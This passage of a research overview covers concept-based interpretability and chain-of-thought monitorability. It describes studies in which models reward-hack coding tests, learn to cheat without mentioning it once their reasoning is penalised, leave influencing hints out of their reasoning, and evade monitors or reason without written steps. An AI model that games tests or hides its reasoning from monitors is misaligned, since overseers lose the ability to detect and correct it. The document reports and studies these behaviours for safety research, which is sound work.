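### How much of a prediction has a name

A concept contribution of 0.88 counts the labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so it does not mean that named concepts explain 88% of each prediction. The technical report gives no separate figure for the labelled ones. Because the unlabelled part is trained to reproduce whatever the labelled part misses, a model whose named concepts did nothing could still get a perfect score.

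Ignoring signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 10/11, or 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score comes entirely from the residual.

Guide Labs' earlier design had no residual. In the trial model, training without one forced the concepts' contribution to 100% but reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The company kept the residual. The drop in accuracy is the most direct evidence in the project that requiring more readability reduces capability. According to the Steerling announcement, deleting the residual from the finished model has little effect on several tests. Both results can be true, because training sometimes drops the residual at random, which prepares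 the model to work without it.

### What an exact sum leaves out

The sum of the concepts and the residual is exact by definition, because the residual is whatever the concepts fail to cover. It would be exact for any set of directions, including random ones. Guide Labs stresses the contrast with sparse autoencoders, which only approximate a model's internal state, but they would be exact too if researchers added back their error. The sum is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts' names are accurate.

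The sum also does not explain how Steerling's 32 attention and MLP layers determine which concepts are active. A step-by-step diagram in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the concepts entering only after those layers. If the loan officer that treated applicants differently by religion were a model of this kind, the sum might correctly show that a concept called "personal debt" raised the score of the word "rejected". It would not show that a sentence about religion had activated that concept.

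Guide Labs partly addresses this by estimating how much each word of the prompt affected a concept. That could show the influence of the sentence about religion, but not how the layers used it. The company also retrieves training passages that resemble an output, but says this finds similar text, not the text that caused the output. Guide Labs does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

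A concept's name can also become inaccurate, even though the arithmetic stays correct, when the concept carries information the name doesn't describe. Researchers call this concept leakage. The technical report gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Training encourages leakage because the extra information helps the model predict text. To prevent it, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own activations with the true labels during training. When it phased this out early in a trial, the model predicted text just as well, so the loss did not reveal that alignment had stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7.

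The model is built so that every active concept changes the scores in the final step. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, is therefore wrong about that step when it objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The objection is stronger if it is about what the names mean, or whether people can use them to control the model.

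Guide Labs tested control by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state and having Mistral Small rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. This worked poorly after the main training run. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction, a problem they link to rarer concepts. The exact sum alone therefore did not give people reliable control. The researchers then trained the model to respond to the added directions, which raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.15. This was about as effective as putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, which had scored 1.16 before the extra training.

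All of these results come from Guide Labs. The company has released the base model's weights, so other researchers can check whether the concept names are still accurate on text chosen so that concepts that usually occur together appear separately.

### Whose concepts

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, supports the general approach and would rather have developers choose how a model represents concepts, as they choose how it splits text into tokens. When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, only some of its features reappear, so concepts found after training may be accidents of one run. Steerling's list of concepts stays the same from one run to the next, but two models may still use the same named concept differently.

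Someone has to choose the concepts, though, and Shani warns that fixing them too early may merge distinctions that a model would otherwise have learned. Shani adds that it is unclear whether more scale or training would fix this. Steerling's list of concepts depends on which text Guide Labs sampled and how Mistral Small tagged it. About 38% of the concepts concern science, and only 8 of the 33,732 labels were chosen for their relevance to alignment, so the list would offer little to someone worried about deception.

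The list also consists mostly of topics, and many steps in reasoning are not topics. If Steerling added 36 and 59, an active concept called "arithmetic" would show people the subject but not the method. Adding topics together also doesn't capture how they relate, a weakness that Shani calls a lack of compositionality. The concepts "dog", "man" and "bite" have the same sum in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so the model has to represent who bit whom with something that has no name.

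Steerling has limited bearing on the argument about alien concepts, because concept loss and alignment cover only ideas that were on the list before training began. If a more capable model developed a useful distinction that no person had drawn, it would probably appear among the unlabelled concepts or in the residual. If it appeared among the unlabelled concepts, the concept contribution could even rise. The model could also get better at recognising labelled concepts such as investing and fire resistance, and so look more readable, while relying on them less.

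Guide Labs could look for this by reporting the labelled and unlabelled contributions separately at each scale. If the labelled share held steady on difficult scientific problems as models improved, that would count against the pessimists' view. If it fell, people could at least see how much the model had come to rely on unlabelled concepts, which there is no simple way to measure in an ordinary model.

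## Whether written reasoning can be kept readable as models improve

Weight-sparse circuits and named concepts both require developers to build models differently, but written reasoning does not. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. Developers trained models to write it because it improved their answers. Researchers then found that by reading it, or having another AI model read it, they could catch things the answer alone did not reveal.

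How well this works depends on a model's monitorability. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In 2026, several abilities that make models harder to monitor grew quickly, but researchers also showed that training can restore some of what a model's reasoning used to reveal.

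### Why people can read it at all

A transformer passes information up through its layers but never back down. If a model has 50 layers, whatever it works out before choosing its next token has to fit into a chain of 50 steps, even if the prompt is a whole book. A problem that needs 200 steps, each depending on the one before, will not fit. But when the model writes down an intermediate result, that text goes in at the bottom of the stack, and the model can take another 50 steps from there. After writing $n$ tokens, a model with $L$ layers can have completed a chain of up to

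$$L(n+1)$$

steps by the time it chooses the next token. With 50 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, that is 50,050 steps instead of 50.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading labs and outside organisations, concludes that any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through written text, which serves as the model's working memory. The tokens in that text could in principle mean anything, but Korbak and colleagues think models keep using words roughly as people do because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

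The usual training method also makes written reasoning useful as evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers mostly score the final answer, not the reasoning. A model can therefore learn to leave a shortcut out of its answer, where mentioning it would lower the score, and still describe it in its reasoning. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have often written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

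Korbak and colleagues distinguish between reasoning a model has to write down and reasoning it only tends to write down. A monitor has a chance to see a complicated plan if the model cannot carry it out without writing down the steps, but a mere tendency to write them down may disappear.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Exame also describes a reply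 by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The percentages therefore probably understate how much the written reasoning reveals, though a monitor looking for a mention of the hint would still have missed most cases.

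### What could make it unreadable

Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers train models today. More reinforcement learning could erode it, since rewarding correct answers does not favour clear English, and in earlier experiments language models drifted away from English under such rewards. Developers could also start rewarding the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive. Even training only the answers to please human raters can unintentionally change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Finally, a new architecture could carry out long chains of reasoning in its internal numbers without having to write them down.

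OpenAI has already made a partial version of that last change. It altered its architecture so that models can compute for longer before writing each token, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. In the example above, this is like raising the 50, so that the same amount of text records a smaller share of the steps. Korbak and Balesni had joined OpenAI by then. The company fired them and a third safety researcher around the start of October 2026, after all three had raised concerns about models concealing their thinking. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

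The argument from necessity also has a gap, because necessity protects people only if the most dangerous actions require difficult reasoning. An AI system with access to a power grid, for example, might do serious damage with one short command. Korbak and colleagues think many dangerous actions do require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning and avoiding notice, but they call it an open question whether this holds in general.

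### Why rewarding good-looking reasoning backfires

If a model's reasoning mentions cheating, the obvious remedy is to penalise it. Suppose a model earns 1 point whenever its code passes a set of tests, and loses 0.8 points whenever a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning. With invented success rates, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Passes the tests | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
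|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest solution | 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes something innocent | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, cheating gets the same reward whether or not the model writes about it. The penalty makes the reward for cheating that the model writes about lower than the reward for honest work, as the developer intended, but cheating that the model doesn't mention still gets the highest reward. The penalty would work only if the model could not cheat without writing about it, or if the monitor could detect cheating some other way.

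This happens in real training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied this kind of pressure while training a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The version they selected cheated on 86.3% of the problems, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating.

Olah's idea of rewarding models for showing their work runs into the same difficulty. It may still be worth doing in some form, because rewarding sound steps could make a model reason more safely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves open in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this could be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. Korbak and colleagues also allow for such a trade-off. OpenAI has committed not to train directly on the reasoning of its leading models.

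Showing the reasoning to users creates a subtler version of the problem. Users could report odd or worrying passages, but companies would then want those passages to look safe. Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether to show users the reasoning. A developer who wants a communicative system would naturally polish the text for its reader, which could make it clearer but less reliable as evidence of how the model reasons.

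Plausible text may mislead a monitor that would otherwise have noticed a problem. In a simulated security test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of the violations. When it also received the full reasoning, it missed 51%, according to Exame. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the drop in detection or give the number of records, and AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. The result is a good reason to check each monitor with and without the reasoning, though not to stop reading it.

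### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) measured how often each of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, followed instructions about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The models struggled, which was good news for monitoring because a model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either.

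The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% for the models that OpenAI counted as current and frontier. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum of 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models understood what the researchers wanted. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted in its reasoning that it had just used the word, then used it four more times. When similar instructions applied to the final answer, the models complied between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

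OpenAI did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and proposed tracking them as an early warning. The warning came within six months, when OpenAI published results from the same kind of test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026). For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking had complied 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

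The 60.9% is not directly comparable with the 15.4% from March, because models follow such an instruction more easily over a short text. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 0.3%, for example, was for reasoning of 10,000 characters, roughly twice as long as the reasoning behind the 60.9%. But the three OpenAI models in September produced reasoning of the same length, so length does not explain the rise from 1.7% to 60.9%.

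OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but if those warnings depend partly on what the reasoning reveals, some of the drop could be because the reasoning reveals less.

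AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps, and estimated how long each problem would take a strong competition student. Models tested earlier could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes at most. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Models can therefore already do some of the unwritten reasoning that pessimists expected, at least in mathematics.

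Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In their tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Recent models also avoided detection more often than earlier ones in simulated tests, though OpenAI found that more control over written reasoning did not always make a model better at avoiding detection.

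### Better prediction, fewer written steps

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Jeffrey Wang and colleagues published in November, suggests that the trend has a cause that is harder to fix than careless training. They studied how well models reason without writing and how well models control what they write. The ability to reason without writing improves as pretraining improves.

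Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and researchers often measure its success by perplexity. If $\ell$ is the average loss per token in nats,

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\ell}$$

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Cutting the loss to 1.9 lowers perplexity to 6.7. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. A plausible explanation is that human text often gives conclusions without the working, so a model has to work out the missing steps internally to predict what comes next.

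Every developer wants lower perplexity, because it makes a model better at almost everything. If it also makes written steps less necessary, developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving the reasoning alone. Some architectural changes have the same effect, but developers can choose whether to make them.

The findings on controllability are harder to reconcile. In OpenAI's March study, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the controllability of the small open model OLMo-3-7B by more than a factor of ten. In the November study, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. Both results may be right, since OLMo's run covered only mathematics and commercial models are trained on far more. But nobody can now rely on reinforcement learning to keep controllability low.

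OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, because a model that can reason silently may still write everything down. The researchers also caution, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, that a model's being able to alter its reasoning does not prove that it intends to deceive. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

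### Readability that nobody trained for

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more revealing without anyone asking it to. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models, with 1.5 and about 4 billion parameters, and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. At intervals they slipped hints into test questions and asked a monitor to tell from the reasoning whether the hint had mattered. They scored the result as

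$$\text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of other cases cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 70% and clears 80% scores 0.56. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

The table shows how much the score rose, averaged over both models, for four kinds of training problem.

| Training problems | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
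| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures slightly overstate the effect because they use the best score in the first 300 steps, and a noisy curve will have some high points by chance. Even so, most of the improvement came early, and it depended on the training problems. Models did not become easier to monitor in step with their ability to solve problems, and their reasoning revealed less on harder questions.

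Developers can use this by adding a stage of training on instruction-following alone. When Xiong and colleagues first trained the larger model on everything except instruction-following and then added 600 steps of this training, its best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without the extra stage. However, practice at following instructions might also help a model follow instructions about its reasoning, the ability OpenAI wants to keep low.

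The cause of the gains matters more than their size. Xiong and colleagues found that the gains came mainly because the models gave a narrower range of responses and paid more attention to the prompt. The answers did not depend more on the reasoning than before. A model that pays close attention to a hint may mention it more often, which helps a monitor looking for hints, even if the written steps play no larger part in producing the answer.

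### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues train for monitorability deliberately. They reward a model's reasoning for how much it reveals about what the model then does. For a prompt $x$, the model produces $n$ reasoning texts $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for each pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_1) + \dots + \pi(o_i \mid x, z_n)}{n}$$

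Here $\pi(o \mid x, z)$ is the probability the model gives output $o$ after the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $z$, and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. The numerator inside the logarithm is the output's probability given its own reasoning, and $\bar{p}_i$ is its average probability given each of the reasoning texts in the group. The reward estimates mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already read the prompt.

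Suppose a user needs to arrive by noon and asks which train to take. The model writes two reasoning texts:

- Text A works out that the 10:15 arrives at 11:50 and the 10:40 at 12:10.
- Text B consists of "I should check the timetable carefully and pick the best option."

Both times, the model answers "the 10:15", which can count as one token here. After text A it gives this answer a probability of 0.9, and after text B a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.7. The rewards are

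$$r_A = \log\frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx 0.25, \qquad r_B = \log\frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx -0.34$$

Training therefore makes reasoning like text A more likely. If both texts had led to the answer with probability 0.9, both rewards would have been zero, because a reader would have learned no more from one than from the other.

Anwar and colleagues want to improve a model's least clear reasoning, but a model could raise its average reward by making its clearest reasoning even clearer. They therefore give every text in the top quarter of a group the same reward, so that differences among the rest drive training.

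This method uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour, so it removes the incentive that produced silent cheating in the earlier example. It also covers kinds of misbehaviour that developers did not anticipate.

But the reward is for predicting the output, and a text can do that without explaining it. "I will recommend the 10:15" would score at least as well as the calculation. That may be enough for a monitor watching for a harmful action, but not for a person who wants to know why the model chose the 10:15. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that the reward can encourage information irrelevant to whatever the monitor is looking for. For example, reasoning that announces a formal tone helps to predict a formal reply.

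### Discouraging a private code

The reward has a more worrying loophole. A model could begin its reasoning with "blue" when its answer will be "the 10:15" and "green" when it will be "the 10:40". The reasoning would then predict the answer almost perfectly, but no reader would understand it.

To use such a code, the model has to change what it does after reading the word "blue". Anwar and colleagues make that expensive. They give the trained model and the original the same prompt and the same reasoning, and penalise differences between the probabilities that the two assign to each output. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence, whose standard form is

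$$\sum_o \frac{\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(o \mid x, z) - \pi_{\text{old}}(o \mid x, z)\right)^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o \mid x, z)}$$

If "blue" meant nothing to the original model, it would give each train a probability of 0.5. A code that raised the 10:15 to 0.95 and lowered the 10:40 to 0.05 would have a divergence of

$$\frac{0.45^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.45^2}{0.5} = 0.81$$

The timetable calculation in text A has a divergence of zero, as long as the new model still gives the answer a probability of 0.9 after reading it. The model can therefore earn its reward with a smaller penalty by writing text that already meant something to the original model. The penalty discourages codes but does not rule them out, because training allows a limited amount of divergence.

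The constraint fixes what the model does after a given text, but the model can still write different texts. A model that used to cheat silently could start mentioning the cheating, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it could start writing honest reasoning and then follow it, which they call replacement.

They tried the method on the programming model that had learned to cheat silently, passing the tests it could see while failing others the researchers had held back.

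| Training | Cheats | Solves the problem properly | Cheating that the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Honest solutions became more common even though the method never rewards correct code. The original model could already write correct code after honest reasoning, and training made it reason that way more often. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

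The table is stronger evidence that the constraint protects useful abilities than that it stops models from inventing private codes. The monitor read the reasoning as ordinary text, and it caught even more of the cheating when the researchers left the constraint out. It should have caught less if the model without the constraint had invented a code. Codes may be a danger only in longer training or in more capable models.

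### Restoring reasoning that training had shortened

Every token costs money, which gives most developers a simpler reason to weaken written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 200 steps to reason more briefly while still answering correctly. They then applied their method and measured how much monitorability it restored and how much of the saving remained.

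An AI judge scored each reasoning text from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer) and for legibility (whether a person could follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean, so a text with 4 for coverage and 1 for legibility gets

$$\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$$

and not 2.5. In the table, the scores after the repair follow from the reported percentages.

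| Test | Original | After shortening | After the repair | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

If shortening had cut a typical GPQA text from 1,000 tokens to 400, keeping 80.2% of the saving would leave about 520 tokens. With those 120 extra tokens, the developer would recover more than half of the lost monitorability.

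Recovery was weakest on AIME, where it also took the most tokens. The researchers had done both the shortening and the repair on GPQA questions, so the AIME result suggests that the effect carries over only partly to another field. Long mathematical arguments are also where readers most need the missing steps. The losses were small, at most about a third of a point on a four-point scale, so the experiment does not show that the method can make truly hard-to-read reasoning readable again.

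A judge's score also measures how the text looks to a reader. Anwar and colleagues therefore tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. They cut each text off at different points and measured how much each added passage changed the probability of the final answer. The share of shortened GPQA texts with at least one passage that clearly mattered rose from 37.4% before the repair (95% interval 30.8% to 43.9%) to 41.9% after it (34.8% to 49.0%), an increase that could easily be chance. As with the gains that Xiong and colleagues found, the text became more informative without clear evidence that the model relied on it more.

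The method also helped models that nobody had damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, it made monitors better at predicting from a 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished reasoning whether the model would give an unsafe response. On one of these sets, HarmBench, a small monitor's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, weighting safe and unsafe cases equally.

### How much a detection score proves

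Fu and colleagues trained for monitorability in three other ways. They wrote pairs of prompts identical except for one added influence, such as a suggested answer, and trained models to describe in their reasoning how they handled the influence. In two methods, a model learns from a copy of itself that has received extra guidance about describing the influence. The third rewards reasoning that a judge approves of, which comes close to what Korbak and colleagues warned against. All three generally improved monitorability.

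They also found a weakness in the score that Guan and colleagues had introduced for such tests. Suppose a model picks answer B 40% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. At least half of the B answers with the hint are then due to the hint. In general, if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates without and with it, that share is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Now suppose that a monitor reports the hint's influence in a share $T$ of all the B answers. The share of hint-caused answers that it really catches lies between

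$$\max\left(0, \frac{T + R - 1}{R}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{T}{R}\right)$$

With $T = 0.5$ and $R = 0.5$, the limits are 0 and 1. The monitor may have flagged exactly the answers that the hint caused, or exactly the others. The existing score uses the upper limit, so it would treat this monitor as having caught every answer that the hint caused.

The choice of limit can change the conclusion. On one task with suggested answers to logic problems, training raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 12.45 points when Fu and colleagues used the upper limit, but lowered it by 6.22 points when they used the lower limit. A developer who reported only the upper figure could claim an improvement that had not happened.

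### Writing from need and writing from habit

All these methods change what a model tends to write, but none of them makes the model need to write it. If a model can solve, without writing out its reasoning, a problem that takes a good student 40 minutes, it can probably do some planning that way too, and training can only give it the habit of writing the plan down. Korbak and colleagues consider habit a weaker protection than need, because a model with a reason to hide something could override the habit.

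Training for monitorability may soon be the main protection available. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report AISI published in May, warned that people's ability to oversee AI systems would probably weaken without effective intervention. Training for monitorability could be one such intervention, but Anwar and colleagues have tested their method only on models that researchers had prepared or chosen for the purpose, and they do not yet know whether its effects survive further training. Encouragingly, after they adjusted for length, their training on GPQA did not make the model noticeably better at controlling its reasoning.

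Developers could also use a smaller model that has to write out more of its reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computation for every answer, and this approach works only for tasks that the smaller model can do at all. For a company that handles millions of requests, longer reasoning means higher bills and slower replies.

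## Whether people can learn what a stronger model knows

Readable reasoning helps people check a model, but someone can follow every step of a solution and still be unable to solve the next problem. People have learned what a model knows only if they can use it on new cases without the model's help. Researchers have rarely tested whether people can do this, and the best-known attempt involved four chess grandmasters.

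### A model that teaches

Agentic interpretability is the most ambitious proposal for teaching people what a stronger model knows. Kim and colleagues contrast this conversational method with inspecting a model's internals. In these conversations, which run over many turns, the model takes the initiative, and the model and the person each develop an understanding of the other.

Without information about the user, a model has to guess what to explain. Guessing may be enough for a simple idea, but it is inefficient for a hard one. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. A chess model might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and set positional puzzles that the player can solve only with help.

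This method depends on the model cooperating, since a deceptive model could steer the conversation away from whatever mattered most. Even an honest model could fail to mention something important because it never came up. Kim and colleagues accept that an interactive method will be less complete, and want to develop it while models still mostly cooperate.

A model that tries to teach people what it knows may also be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to state the rules of their grammar.

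The method is hard to evaluate because each conversation depends on the learner, a problem they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Suppose researchers want to compare two versions of a teaching model. One learner asks the first version for a diagram, another asks the second for an example, and the conversations diverge. If the second learner does better, the cause could be the model, the learner or the question. Giving everyone the same transcript would not help, because the method works by adapting to each person.

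Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in learners during development and then measuring what real people can do. For example, if a model has explained what it considers a good answer, people should be able to predict how it will rate answers they haven't seen. The proposal relies on hypothetical examples, so the closest evidence comes from an earlier experiment that involved no conversation.

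### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess solely by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

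AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the search produces one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal numbers $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the same for a rejected line. Schut and colleagues look for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

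$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \leq T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. (A vector of zeros satisfies this trivially, so it doesn't count.) If $v$ represented "active pieces", the preferred line would have at least as much piece activity as the rejected one at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

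This produces many vectors, most of them useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

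The second filter was novelty. The researchers extracted basic patterns of network activity from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human patterns} - \text{error using AlphaZero's patterns}$$

If the human patterns leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.20, the novelty is 0.10. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive no matter how many patterns the researchers used. This second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

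However, the novelty filter compares games, and grandmasters know many ideas that they seldom play. A concept could pass the filter because people understand it but usually reject it.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

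| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Because scores change by whole puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. Results for concepts taught to the same player also aren't independent.

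A bigger problem is that the human test had no comparison group. The researchers also trained an AI student on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random lines from AlphaZero. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

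The players' comments help show what they learned. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a grandmaster who went from solving none of four puzzles on one concept to solving two of four. In one of the first puzzles, the player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, to tempt Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pushed pawn weakened the protection around Black's king, and in one continuation this let White profitably give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained how White could use the pushed pawn to attack. Such an explanation is better evidence of understanding than a matching move.

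Another concept was to value space on the board over extra pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but rejected the right move in the last round because Black could try to keep an extra pawn. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they had noticed.

The researchers could not fully put the concepts into words, and they warn that their descriptions may miss some of the depth. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, which is how chess players often train. In a field without a ready supply of puzzles, people would probably need a way to talk about a new concept.

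### Words for concepts that have no name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such concepts. They add a new token to a language model's vocabulary, use it in prompts and train only its embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for that token. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves as before for anyone who doesn't use the word.

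The training data consist of prompts $x$ that contain the new word, each with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Training looks for the embedding that minimises the average loss

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model favours the preferred response. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

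In the first experiment, Hewitt and colleagues told Gemma, Google's open model, to "ensure" that its responses fell within a length range, such as 600 to 1,000 words. None of its responses to the test prompts did. When they replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on responses of the right length, many more responses fell within the range.

The second concerned variety. Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. If it guessed at random, its chance of success after $n$ guesses would be

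$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^n$$

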